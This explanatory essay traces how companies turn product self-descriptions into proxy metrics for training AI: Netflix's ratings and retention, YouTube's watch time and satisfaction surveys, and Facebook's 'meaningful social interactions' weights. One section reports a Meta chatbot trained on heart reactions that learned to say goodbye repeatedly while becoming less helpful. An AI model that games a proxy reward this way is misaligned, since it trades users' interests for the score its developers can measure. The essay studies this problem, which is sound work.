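# How a product's self-description shapes the metrics its AI is trained on

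## From a product description to a training objective

Companies tell users, advertisers, investors, judges, regulators and their own staff what their products are. One company says that it runs a rival to television; others say that they have built a friend, an assistant or a forecaster. A product's self-description is the company's statement of what the product is and what it is for. Many of these products depend on machine-learning models. To train a model, engineers pick a quantity, called the objective, and adjust the model to raise or lower it. People inside the company therefore have to turn the self-description into a quantity that can be calculated, and the choices they make in doing so decide a good deal about how the product behaves.

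Suppose the managers of a video service want it to compete with television. Their product goal might be that people spend their evenings on it. A model can't be trained on that goal directly, so somebody picks a proxy metric, a measurable stand-in such as minutes watched. Engineers then build the metric into the system. It can be a label, the right answer attached to each training example ("this viewer watched for eleven minutes"). In a chatbot, it may be a reward signal, a score given to each reply during reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring replies more likely. In a feed, it can be a ranking weight, which sets how much one predicted action, such as a like or a share, counts in a post's combined score. The product goal affects the trained model only through these numbers.

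In *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to Google's engineering practice, Zinkevich defines a metric as any number a team cares about and an objective as a metric the algorithm is designed to optimize. Team members often disagree about the true objective, he writes, and may want to change it once they see what a new model does. He adds that where users' well-being and the company's health are at stake, only human judgement can connect an objective to the nature of the product and to the business plan. A product's self-description could inform that judgement, or everyone could ignore it. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, a paper with co-authors from Meta, Google and Spotify, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) observe that whoever defines the metrics has considerable influence over what a recommender system (software that selects and orders items for each user) does.

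### Why engineers settle for proxies

A platform may want advertising revenue, contented users or a healthier public life. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, these goals don't help much when an algorithm has to choose a post for one user at one moment, because nobody has a good way to measure how such a small decision affects them in the long run. Engagement is how much people use a product, measured in clicks, comments, messages, minutes or visits. It solves this problem because every post yields feedback within seconds.

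Zinkevich similarly advises engineers to train first on behavior they can observe directly and trace to something the system did, such as whether the user clicked a link, downloaded an app or forwarded a message. He recommends saving next-day visits for later tests and not training the model to infer whether the user is happy.

Users can engage with something without valuing it, and that engagement is still logged as a success. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) gives everyday examples of users who reply to a post out of anger, click on an item only to find out what it is, or watch addictive videos out of temptation.

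### Three videos, three winners

Suppose the video service has one slot to fill and three candidates for it. The numbers are invented.

| Video | Chance of a click | Minutes watched per click | Chance that a viewer who clicks is satisfied | Expected minutes | Expected satisfied views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.090 |
| B | 0.10 | 12 | 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.050 |
| C | 0.12 | 6 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.108 |

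The last two columns are products of earlier figures. B's expected minutes are 0.10 × 12, the chance of a click times the minutes watched after one, because people who don't click watch for zero minutes. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay describes YouTube's expected watch time the same way. If the service shows each video to a thousand people, A gets 300 clicks, C gets 120 and B gets 100. B gets 1,200 minutes of watch time, twice A's total. C leaves 108 people satisfied, compared with 50 for B.

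A wins on clicks, B on minutes and C on satisfied views, although the viewers and the facts are the same in each case. More data would make the estimates more precise but would not settle which metric to use. A company that calls itself a rival to television can readily argue for minutes. One that promises to find people something worth watching can argue for satisfied views, but these are harder to measure because servers record clicks and minutes automatically, while satisfaction requires asking people. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes how platforms can do this by asking users short survey questions about individual items and using a model to predict how other users would answer.

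### Where a metric can enter

A product's description shapes its AI most directly through the training target, which is what the model learns to predict or maximize. If the service trains its model on clicks, the model becomes good at finding videos like A, and the time people spend watching after they click doesn't affect its training.

Most large feeds predict several actions at once, though, and then need weights to combine them. The usual formula is a sum,

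score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ,

where each p is a prediction (the probability of a like, say) and each w is a ranking weight. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that the code published by the social network X works like this, with positive weights for actions such as replies and reposts and negative ones for blocks, mutes and reports. In *SurvEval* (2026), a recent design for reordering lists of recommendations, separate parts of the model estimate clicks, watch time, likes and shares, and each estimate gets a "manually specified importance weight".

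The video service could score each candidate by its expected minutes watched plus w times its expected satisfied views, where w is the number of minutes the company decides a satisfied view is worth. C overtakes B once w exceeds about 8.3, even though the model's predictions don't change.

Whether such weights affect a model's training depends on the system's design. In the traditional design that Moehring and colleagues describe, engineers apply fixed weights to finished predictions, so changing a weight reorders the feed without directly changing the predictive model. The change still affects the model eventually, because the new order changes what people see and click, and Zinkevich points out that those clicks are the data for the next round of training. In a more complex design, engineers assign a value to each past behavior, label the data with those values and train a neural network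 on the labels, so the weights shape the model directly. Engineers also use "weights" for settings that balance the errors of several predictions during training. *ReAlign* (2026) distinguishes these from the importance weights, which "encode product-level preferences".

A metric can also enter after training, through an A/B test, an experiment that gives two versions of a product to random groups of users and compares them. Teams use the test to choose among trained models, without changing the models themselves. Zinkevich tells of an engineer, Alice, who improves a model's predictions of which apps people will install. In a live experiment, installs go up but daily active users fall by 5%. Somebody notices the drop at the launch review, and the team abandons the model. Installs were the objective, but daily active users were a launch metric, a measure used to decide whether to release a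 new version. Such conflicts are common enough that *Economic Recommender Systems* (2023), a research review, warns against inferring live performance from tests on stored data, because those tests usually measure prediction accuracy, while live tests measure business value.

Staff targets, the numbers a company uses to judge its product teams, are even less directly connected to the model, but they influence which models get built. Moehring and colleagues write that companies reward teams for short-term gains in usage, and call for platforms to publish these internal targets as well as the ranking weights. Zinkevich notes that individual engineers tend to favor a single objective they can optimize directly, because it gives them a steady stream of launches.

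### The overall evaluation criterion

A single A/B test can raise revenue, lower satisfaction and leave visits unchanged. Kohavi and Longbotham (2023), in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*, therefore advise companies to choose an overall evaluation criterion, a single measure that already includes the trade-offs among the others. It should be measurable within a couple of weeks and still predict the company's long-term goals, and they say finding such a measure is the hard part. Profit is a poor choice because a company can raise it for a while by raising prices. A search engine's market share is also a poor choice because a worse engine forces people to search several times for one answer, which increases its share of searches until they find an alternative. Sessions per user, a count of how often people come back, is a much better measure.

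In their example, a team at Microsoft's search engine Bing tested extra links inside advertisements. The criterion was more revenue per user without harm to key engagement metrics. Revenue rose, but the user metrics got worse and pages loaded more slowly. The team then found that also showing fewer ads per page made the effect on users neutral and still raised revenue by tens of millions of dollars a year. If revenue had been the only criterion, the team would have had no need to reduce the number of ads.

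The criterion is itself a proxy. *Metrics for Experimentation and the Overall Evaluation Criterion* (Kohavi, Tang and Xu, 2020) defines it as a combination of metrics that "is believed to causally impact long-term objectives", and a company can hold that belief for years without checking it.

### Goodhart's law

Proxies tend to become less reliable once they are used as targets. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) traces this idea to Charles Goodhart's observation about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law* quotes Marilyn Strathern's familiar wording from 1997: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Stray and colleagues give the example of school tests, whose scores mean less once promotion depends on them, because teachers begin teaching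 to the test.

*Choosing the Right Weights* (2023) offers a small model of how this happens in a feed. It splits the prediction for each behavior into four parts,

y = v + b + ξ + e,

where v is the item's true value to the user, b is the user's bias toward that behavior, ξ is noise and e is the effort a producer puts into manipulating users. Suppose a platform raises its weight on comments. Producers now gain more by fishing for comments, e grows, and the prediction reveals less about v than it did when the platform chose it.

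This does not make every proxy harmful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that a past correlation between a proxy and a goal does not show that maximizing one will maximize the other. Nor does it show that maximizing the proxy will fail. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) finds that much depends on why items get very high scores. While most of those items really are very good, pushing the proxy higher keeps helping. As large errors become more common relative to large successes, pushing it higher stops helping and eventually does harm.

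A case from Meta shows how a proxy was chosen, trained on and overdone. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) wanted the company's chatbot, Meta AI, to please its users more. Their proxy was the "Love" reaction, a heart that users can attach to a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies get one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts, then used its score in training the chatbot alongside scores for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (0.3). They trained three versions, with weights on hearts of 0, 0.1 and 0.3. These weights are part of the reward, so they directly affect what the model learns.

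In a three-way A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, the weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and the weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%, from 0.1% to about 0.13%. The chatbot also learned to say goodbye more often, because users often leave a heart as they close a conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get one. At the higher weight, the share of replies containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. Both versions showed the effect of Goodhart's law, with helpfulness scores falling by 16% at the higher weight and 4% at the lower. The researchers judged the result at the lower weight a healthy balance.

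### Four questions for every case

Companies whose metrics match their slogans are easy to find, but a match alone isn't enough to show that the slogan influenced the metric. Four questions help establish whether it did.

When judging whether a product's description shaped a metric, which came first matters more than how well the description is worded. A company may pick a metric because it is easy to collect, then write an appealing description afterwards. Han and colleagues write that the true objective is to deliver "utility, delight, and trust", but the sentence appears in a paper finished after the experiments, and they concede that the choice of a signal often begins with "vibes".

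The Meta paper gives the reasons for choosing hearts: they were plentiful enough in total, clearly positive, and correlated with retention (the share of users who come back after a given time). An internal memo or launch review from the time of the decision would be stronger evidence than a published paper, and a later interview would be weaker.

A company's self-description can only have guided its choice of metric if it had more than one usable metric. Meta had alternatives. A rise of ten percentage points in a new user's rate of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of returning in the second week. The same rise in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and a similar rise in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

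A company's revenue model often explains its choice of training objective as well as its self-description does. Edelson argues in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them* that social media companies' business models drive the decisions of the people who design their algorithms. Moehring and colleagues explain that on a platform funded by advertising, more time and engagement mean more revenue. Meta's preference for hearts fits a wish to delight people and a wish to bring them back next week equally well. Similarly, a video service that is funded by advertising, calls itself a rival to television and trains on minutes picks video B under either explanation. If it had picked video C, giving up 480 minutes of watching for every thousand people, its self-description would be the better explanation.

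## Netflix and YouTube: from ratings and views to time watched

Netflix first judged its recommender by how well it predicted star ratings, and YouTube judged its own by how many clicks it got. Both companies later moved toward measuring how long people watch, and now say their goal is long-term satisfaction.

### The Netflix Prize

In 2006 Netflix rented out DVDs by mail. Members kept a queue of titles they wanted, and a system called Cinematch predicted how many stars, from one to five, each member would give a film. That year the company offered a million dollars to anyone who could improve Cinematch by 10%. Two of its engineers, Amatriain and Basilico (2012), in *Netflix Recommendations*, explain that Netflix wanted better recommendations but needed "a proxy question that was easier to evaluate and quantify". It settled on the root-mean-square error (RMSE) of the predicted ratings:

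RMSE = √[ (1/n) × Σ (predicted stars − actual stars)² ]

Suppose a system's predictions for three ratings are off by 0, 1 and 2 stars. The squared errors are 0, 1 and 4, their average is 1.67, and the square root of that, the RMSE, is 1.29. A plain average of the three errors would be 1, so RMSE gives large errors more weight. Predicting each film's average rating for everybody gave an RMSE of about 1.05. Cinematch scored 0.9525, and the contest target was 0.8572, less than a tenth of a star lower.

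To stop teams from gaming the contest, Netflix used two sets of ratings, according to *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*, a contestant's account. A public leaderboard showed each team's error on one set, but the prize depended on the other, whose results only Netflix could see. A team that tuned its entry to the leaderboard gained nothing unless the entry also worked on the hidden ratings.

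After a year, a team called Korbell won an interim prize with an improvement of 8.43%. The team had spent more than 2,000 hours on the work and blended 107 algorithms. Netflix chose the two best. One was matrix factorization, which describes every member and every film with a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. The other was a restricted Boltzmann machine, a simple kind of neural network. A blend of these two had an error of 0.88. Engineers rebuilt them to handle 5 billion ratings instead of the contest's 100 million, and put them into service.

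Netflix awarded the million dollars in 2009 to a team of seven (Fortune, *Box office boffo for brainiacs*, 2009). Their entry blended hundreds of models, and Netflix never deployed all of it. Amatriain and Basilico say this was because the extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort" and because the company's personalization work had moved on to other problems.

The cost argument is plausible because two algorithms had already delivered most of the improvement. The claim about a change of focus dates from 2012 and may oversimplify what happened. When the prize was won, IEEE Spectrum's *Million Dollar Netflix Prize Won* reported that Netflix had already launched a second contest, with $500,000 for the leading team, so it was still willing to pay for this kind of research.

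People's ratings are noisy, which limits how low any system's RMSE can go. Amatriain notes in *Big & Personal* (2013) that this limit was close to the prize threshold, which may explain why the last fractions of improvement took so much effort. RMSE also gives a system as much credit for correcting an error on a film it would never recommend as for correcting an equal error at the top of the list, where the member is choosing.

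### Streaming and subscriptions

Netflix launched its streaming service in 2007, a year into the contest. DVD members chose carefully because exchanging a disc took more than a day. Netflix received no data while they watched. *The Netflix Recommender System*, by two Netflix executives (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015), says a star rating was the main sign that a member had watched a disc at all. Streaming members wanted something to watch immediately, and Netflix could record what they played, whether they finished it, and which recommendations they passed over.

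By 2012 the company's stated objective had changed as well. Amatriain and Basilico write that Netflix wanted to maximize satisfaction and month-to-month retention, "which correlates well with maximizing consumption of video content". Its engineers therefore built rankers that put first the titles a member was most likely to play and enjoy. Amatriain gives a simplified version of such a ranker:

score(u, v) = w₁p(v) + w₂r(u, v) + b

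Here p(v) is the popularity of video v, r(u, v) is the rating the system predicts user u would give it, and b is a constant. A learning algorithm sets the two weights from past behavior. Predicting ratings had been the whole objective of the Netflix Prize, but here the predicted rating is one of two inputs.

Gomez-Uribe and Hunt explain that Netflix decided which algorithms to release mainly by their effect on member retention. All of Netflix's revenue at the time came from subscriptions that members could easily cancel, so the two considered maximizing revenue "fairly equivalent" to maximizing the value members got from the service. But retention was a very insensitive measure, because so many members stayed from month to month that only a very meaningful improvement could move it by even 0.1%. If half the members in a test stay, detecting a difference of that size takes about two million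 people in each group.

Netflix's A/B tests, which ran for two to six months, compared both retention and viewing time, because viewing time was strongly correlated with retention and easier to change. Viewing time had become a metric for deciding what to launch, even though Netflix sold no advertising.

The executives acknowledged that counting hours gives far too much credit to long series, because a member who discovers one may watch it for weeks, while counting distinct titles probably favors films too much. They had other measures, such as the time before a member first presses play, but could not tell whether higher or lower values were better. A quick start might mean the suggestions were good, but a slow one might mean the member had read the descriptions and chosen well. Retention is also an imperfect measure of value, since someone may keep subscribing just to watch one series.

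Matrix factorization, part of the contest's legacy, has held up well. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, a study based on Netflix viewing data, estimates that replacing the current recommender with matrix factorization would reduce engagement by 4%, and that ranking by popularity would reduce it by 12%. On those figures, matrix factorization would keep about two thirds of the current recommender's advantage over a popularity ranking. Because the comparison is based on engagement, it can't show whether members would be more or less pleased with what they watched.

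### YouTube gives up clicks

Cristos Goodrow took charge of YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011, when his team valued video views above everything else. The engineers used machine learning to make the recommender maximize clicks, he recalls in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015). Views rose sharply, but the team then noticed that people were switching from video to video without finishing them. Someone searching for footage of a recent fight might click on a picture of a punch and find a man in his living room talking about the fight. If the viewer tried several such videos before giving up, the system counted each click as a success.

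On March 15, 2012, YouTube made watch time the deciding factor in its recommendations, and daily views immediately fell by about 20%. As many people visited the site as before, and they watched for longer. Some video makers lost much of their advertising income. One told Goodrow that he had quit his job to make videos and could no longer pay his mortgage.

The earliest explanation came from Laura Lee, who ran some of YouTube's partnerships with entertainment companies. About a month after the change, she told a conference panel that video makers had been gaming the system through thumbnails. Digital Trends' *YouTube's 'Time Watched' signal was implemented because of misleading thumbnail previews* reports that they would insert five seconds of irrelevant and often lewd footage just to use one frame of it as the thumbnail. Lee said YouTube ran many A/B tests and concluded that this was a bad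 experience and that "the users might not come back".

In August 2012 YouTube explained the change in a post titled *Why We Focus on Watch Time*. The post begins by comparing YouTube with television, though it also mentions the thumbnails. People were watching more than 4 billion hours of YouTube a month, while the average household watched several hours of television a day. YouTube would have to grow a lot to become "the most important media in more people's lives". The company also took longer viewing as a sign of happier viewers, and noted that it gave its partners more opportunities to earn revenue.

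According to the post, the recommender now favored videos that lengthened a person's whole viewing session, including whatever they watched next. Some video makers had been shortening their videos so that viewers would finish a larger share of them, but YouTube told them this wouldn't help. Padding a video wouldn't necessarily help either, because viewers leave when they get bored.

In 2015, Goodrow was still comparing YouTube with television. He wanted the site to work like a television that always showed the program you would most like to see, and he believed that for every person on earth, YouTube already had about a hundred hours of video that they would love. Watch time was then growing by 50% a year. Later, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Cristos Goodrow* episode, the host put viewing at more than a billion hours a day, compared with roughly 130 million in 2012.

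### How minutes become a training target

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes a system in which one model picks out candidate videos and another ranks them. The ranking model learned to predict watch time through a small change to logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no event such as a click. *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* later explained the mathematics.

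Each time YouTube shows someone a video, it creates one training example, called an impression. Ordinary logistic regression gives all impressions equal weight. YouTube instead weighted each clicked impression by the time the person spent watching, and gave each unclicked one a weight of 1.

Take N similar impressions, of which k led to a click, and let S be the total time watched after those clicks. If the model assigns them all the same probability q, training minimizes the loss

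L(q) = −S log q − (N − k) log(1 − q).

The loss is lowest where its slope is zero, which is where S/q = (N − k)/(1 − q). Rearranging gives the odds that the model learns:

q/(1 − q) = S/(N − k) = (S/N) × 1/(1 − k/N).

S/N is the average watch time per impression, and k/N is the share of impressions that led to a click. When that share is small, the last factor is close to 1 and the odds are approximately the expected watch time. Logistic regression produces the logarithm of the odds, so YouTube could rank videos by the exponential of the model's output.

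A simulation in the same explanation confirms this. With a click rate of 0.1%, the average watch time and the learned odds were both 0.0582. With a click rate of 50%, the average was 6.3 and the odds were 12.6, twice as high, as the formula predicts.

The approximation is rough for the three invented videos because their click rates are unusually high. The weighted model would learn odds of 0.86 for A, 1.33 for B and 0.82 for C. B still ranks first, but A moves ahead of C even though it has fewer expected minutes, because the formula overstates expected minutes for videos that people click on often.

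This loss does not include the viewer's opinion of the video. One twelve-minute view of B adds as much weight as six two-minute views of A, whether or not the viewers enjoyed what they watched.

### Satisfaction surveys and "quality watch time"

YouTube came to see a problem with using time watched as a measure. In *On YouTube's recommendation system*, a company post from 2021, Goodrow admits that he has sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube therefore asks viewers in surveys to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". A model predicts the ratings of viewers who don't respond, and YouTube checks it against survey responses held back from training.

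YouTube began predicting star ratings after Netflix had stopped treating them as the main goal. YouTube uses the ratings to adjust its measure of watch time, so a satisfied viewer who watches for twenty minutes still contributes more valued watch time than an equally satisfied viewer who watches for two.

A YouTube spokeswoman said the recommender began focusing on satisfaction in 2016, according to *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019). Unnamed insiders told Bergen and Shaw that YouTube had introduced two internal metrics in the two years before the article appeared. One was the total time people spent on the site, including reading and writing comments. The other, "quality watch time", was supposed to identify videos that did something more constructive than keep people looking at their phones.

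YouTube had not yet decided how to calculate quality. The choice mattered because the company used such metrics as goals when deciding how to pay staff and build software, including the recommender. The company would not comment on the new metrics or say whether it had abandoned plain watch time.

Becca Lewis, a researcher at Stanford University, told the reporters that viewer feedback would not solve the problem of extremist videos, because the people who watch them tend to like them. Likes outnumbered dislikes by more than thirty to one on the latest videos of one channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy. Goodrow concedes in his 2021 post that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the earth is flat, but writes that YouTube still doesn't want to recommend it. The company pays people to judge how authoritative or misleading videos are, trains models to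 copy their judgements, and lets the results override clicks, watch time and survey answers.

One of these interventions also exposed a weakness in the watch-time ranking. After YouTube demoted sensational tabloid videos, total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. Evidently, a ranker that predicts the minutes watched per impression can promote videos that reduce the site's total viewing time later.

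YouTube's engineering papers show how the company added measures of satisfaction to its recommendation models. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (2019) describes a single system that predicts both engagement, such as clicks, and satisfaction, such as likes and ratings. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* (2021) uses survey answers as a proxy for satisfaction and examines ways to train on them despite their scarcity.

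In *Learned Ranking Function*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2024) then replaced YouTube's hand-designed formula for combining predictions with a model trained by reinforcement learning. Its main reward is "user satisfaction on watches", measured much as in the 2021 research. Other objectives act as constraints. The model credits a video with its lift, which is the future reward if the viewer clicks on it minus the future reward if the viewer leaves the page.

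A viewer who leaves a page may come back through the home page or a search, so leaving isn't always a loss. In one experiment, the engineers ignored this by setting the value of leaving to zero. Satisfaction from the watch page's own recommendations rose by 0.2%, but total satisfaction across YouTube fell by 0.46%. A team responsible only for the watch page could have recorded that change as a success.

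### What the companies say they optimize now

YouTube's help pages in 2026 say the recommender's goals are to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction". Another page lists YouTube's main signals, including watch history, and says surveys help the system measure satisfaction, "not just watch time". Neither page says how much weight each signal gets. Internal documents on time-spent goals that have come out in court are better evidence than such public statements.

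Netflix describes its goal in almost the same words. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) presents a new ranker, built on a large language model, that reads a member's viewing history as text and scores the whole catalog. Its stated objective is "expected long-term member utility", "rather than short-term engagement alone", and the paper calls this utility a proxy for satisfaction and retention.

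The paper's problem statement makes satisfaction the goal, but time spent watching still helps determine which training examples count as successes. The model learns to give high scores to titles that led to "high-quality" engagement, such as long plays and strong explicit feedback, with thresholds that differ by type of content. Additional reward signals then reweight the examples to steer the model toward long-term value and business goals. In a large A/B test, the new ranker beat the existing one on Netflix's main metrics.

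Netflix (2024) has acknowledged that a new model may score higher on the proxy reward in offline tests but leave members less satisfied in live ones. When this happens, Netflix refines the reward and tests again.

### Was YouTube only repairing a metric?

Perhaps YouTube changed its objective in 2012 only because people were gaming the old one, and added the comparison with television later. The dates support this view, since Lee blamed misleading thumbnails about a month after the switch and the post about television followed in August. Her remarks are also better evidence of motive than Goodrow's recollections from 2015 and 2021, although she worked on partnerships, not on the recommender, and was speaking at Ad:Tech, an advertising conference.

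Gaming explains why YouTube abandoned clicks, but not why it chose minutes watched. The company could have ignored clicks that viewers regretted within seconds, rewarded videos that people finished, or surveyed viewers, as it did later. Each method would have hurt a video that used five seconds of lewd footage as bait. But these methods might have favored different videos than minutes watched does, as B and C illustrate.

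To catch misleading thumbnails, YouTube needed only to measure how long people watched each video. It also rewarded videos for lengthening the whole viewing session, which makes more sense for a company that compares itself with an evening of television.

Focusing on time watched makes just as much sense for a company that sells advertising, as Business Insider pointed out. The August post gives television, happier viewers and partner revenue together as reasons, so it doesn't show which one was decisive, though a launch review from March 2012 might.

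Netflix is a slightly useful comparison because it adopted viewing time as a metric without any advertising revenue. Like YouTube, it described itself in terms of television. "We are inventing Internet television", Netflix executives Gomez-Uribe and Hunt wrote in 2015. But Amatriain and Basilico had already tied the company's goals to viewing and retention three years earlier, and Gomez-Uribe and Hunt justify their choice of metric by the subscription model, without mentioning television. They also had usable alternatives, including the number of distinct titles played.

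Netflix's product changed before its metrics did. Streaming gave the company a record of what people watched and a reason to care about what they wanted that evening. This account rests on articles that employees wrote for publication, and the 2012 post is also a recruiting advertisement, so the real order of events may have been messier. On the available evidence, though, the subscription model and the new data explain Netflix's metrics well enough without the slogan.

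YouTube's shift to satisfaction metrics is harder to attribute to revenue. Bergen and Shaw point out that vaguer metrics could slow the growth of advertising sales. They also report that the metrics introduced shortly before 2019 were meant to reward advertiser-friendly videos, after some advertisers began boycotting YouTube in March 2017. The boycotts may well have prompted "quality watch time", but they came too late to explain the 2016 change to the recommender.

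## Facebook: how "meaningful social interactions" became a ranking formula

In January 2018, Facebook announced a change to how it ranked posts in News Feed, the personalized list people see when they open the app. The change matched Facebook's description of itself as a place to keep up with friends. Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* that "Facebook was built to bring people closer together and build relationships." Facebook would now predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and show them higher in the feed. It would also favor posts from friends and family over those from publishers and businesses, which could expect to lose reach and watch time. Facebook would continue to demote "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting, because it did not consider those comments meaningful.

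Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented the change as a sacrifice. Fortune (2018) reported that he wanted his product teams to move from helping people find relevant content to helping them "have more meaningful social interactions", even though he expected people to spend less time on Facebook at first. Weeks later he announced that time spent had already fallen by about 5% in the last quarter of 2017. That drop followed earlier changes, including some to video recommendations, according to WGBH (2018), so it was not an effect of the new ranking. He also gave investors a business reason (Fortune, 2018): "When you care about something, you're willing to see ads to experience it."

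The thousands of pages of internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave to American regulators and Congress in 2021 describe a more urgent problem. Hagey and Horwitz report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that comments, likes and reshares fell throughout 2017. People had been posting less about their own lives for years, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. One data scientist later wrote that teams "never really figured out why metrics declined", though they suspected that video and other professional content was part of the reason. In a training video, an employee said that the company had an ethical duty not to turn users into zombies, and that "people will probably leave the app if it's bad for them".

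### The formula

Facebook's staff had little time to turn the phrase into numbers. In *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz quotes an internal note from December 21, 2017, which says the News Feed team chose meaningful interactions as its goal in November. The team then had "a little over one month" to decide how much a comment should count compared with a like.

The team surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also analyzed experiments in which some posts received a few extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write after getting that feedback. The resulting metric, meaningful social interactions or MSI, was a weighted count:

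MSI = t × (likes + 5 × reactions + 5 × plain reshares + 15 × RSVPs + 30 × significant comments, messages and reshares)

A reaction is an emoji such as "love" or "angry", a plain reshare has no added text, and an RSVP is a reply to an event invitation. Hagey and Horwitz put an RSVP at 30 points, but the final weight in the note for the first half of 2018 is 15. The multiplier t depended on how the people involved were connected, and was 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

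A comment was "significant" if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words, so "You are a complete idiot" would qualify but "Lovely picture" would be too short.

Facebook measured its success by these points and organized the feed to produce as many as possible. Suppose one user posts a family photo that only friends see, and another posts an article about gun control that starts an argument among strangers. The counts below are invented, and interactions between friends keep their full value.

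| Interaction | Points each | Family photo | Points | Argument | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 60 | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Reactions | 5 | 6 "love" | 30 | 10 "angry" | 50 |
| Significant comments | 30 | 2 | 60 | 20 | 600 |
| Total before the multiplier | | | 150 | | 660 |
| Multiplier | | | × 1 | | × 0.3 |
| MSI | | | 150 | | 198 |

The argument scores higher than the photo, even though it has 40 interactions and the photo has 68. A five-word insult from a stranger adds nine points after the discount, as much as likes from nine friends. Two people who keep insulting each other can supply all twenty comments.

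Facebook ranked posts in the feed by predictions of these interactions. One component, called "downstream MSI", raised a post's rank if people were likely to comment on it or share it as it passed along a chain of reshares. Many of those people would have no connection to its author.

A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change", because the feed already took likes, comments and shares into account. She said that significant research had gone into the metric and that the company had tested three versions on some users before launch.

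### Five points for anger

Facebook gave reactions a weight of five before it introduced MSI. It had added the emoji reactions in 2016, and in 2017, while trying to reverse the decline in posting and conversation, it began counting each one as five likes. It reasoned that choosing an emoji took more effort than pressing "like" and showed a stronger feeling. Publicly, the company said only that reactions counted "a little more than likes", according to the Washington Post investigation *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021).

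Facebook also used high weights to promote new features. For example, it wanted people to stream live video, so it let the weight for live video go as high as 600 times the normal value. According to an internal document, this helped some low-quality videos spread extremely fast.

Staff saw the risk in the reaction weights early. In a message reproduced by Nieman Lab (2021), one asked whether the weights would give the feed "a higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content". The same person warned that favoring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague answered, "It's possible." Zuckerberg once encouraged users to press "angry" on things they disliked, although the ranking formula would count the click toward showing more of them.

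In 2018 Facebook cut the value of every reaction to four points. The following year its data scientists found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on political and health misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news. By July 2019 employees were proposing to count some reactions the same as a like, or not at all. A worldwide version of the plan was stopped at the last minute. A staff member later wrote that "the voice of caution won out", meaning the company preferred not to treat one emotion differently from another.

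The Cato Institute has defended the original weights, arguing that a rarer reaction is a stronger sign of interest and that people used "love" far more often than "angry". The second point is correct. A 2020 document recorded 429 million angry reactions a week, against 11 billion loves and 63 billion likes. At five points each, angry reactions would supply about 2 billion points a week and loves 55 billion. But the feed ranks individual posts, and angry reactions were concentrated on the kinds of post Facebook was trying to suppress.

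Scores also had no upper limit, which made the suppression less effective. Facebook could halve the score of a post that its systems judged harmful. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few scored as high as a billion, and those would stay at the top of the feed even after their scores were halved.

In 2020 the company cut every reaction to 1.5 points. That September it set "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. Research had shown that people consistently disliked angry reactions to their own posts. Public relations also had some influence. According to the proposal Metz quotes, staff consulted the communications department on whether zero or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable".

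According to the company's data scientists, users afterwards saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, and were just as active as before. Some of the improvement may have come from other changes Facebook made around the same time. For instance, it stopped counting single-character comments, which had each been worth 15 likes.

So at least one of the feared trade-offs between safety and engagement didn't exist. But removing points for anger fixed only part of the problem. In the invented example, it lowers the argument's score only from 198 to 183, still well above the photo's 150, because nearly all the argument's points come from comments.

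### Complaints about the metric

By most of Facebook's own measures, MSI worked at first. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved daily user numbers. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. But the internal review that Metz cites, from November 2019, credits MSI with increases in revenue and in the time people spent looking at their feeds. Both findings may be true, since people could have spent more time on the feed, Facebook's main product, and less on the rest of the platform.

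When data scientists repeatedly surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many said the quality of their feeds had gone down.

That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to a senior Facebook official. A BuzzFeed list of things that nearly all white people supposedly say had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's articles on animals and self-care had trouble finding an audience. Peretti wrote that the ranking wasn't rewarding content that led to meaningful interactions, and that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

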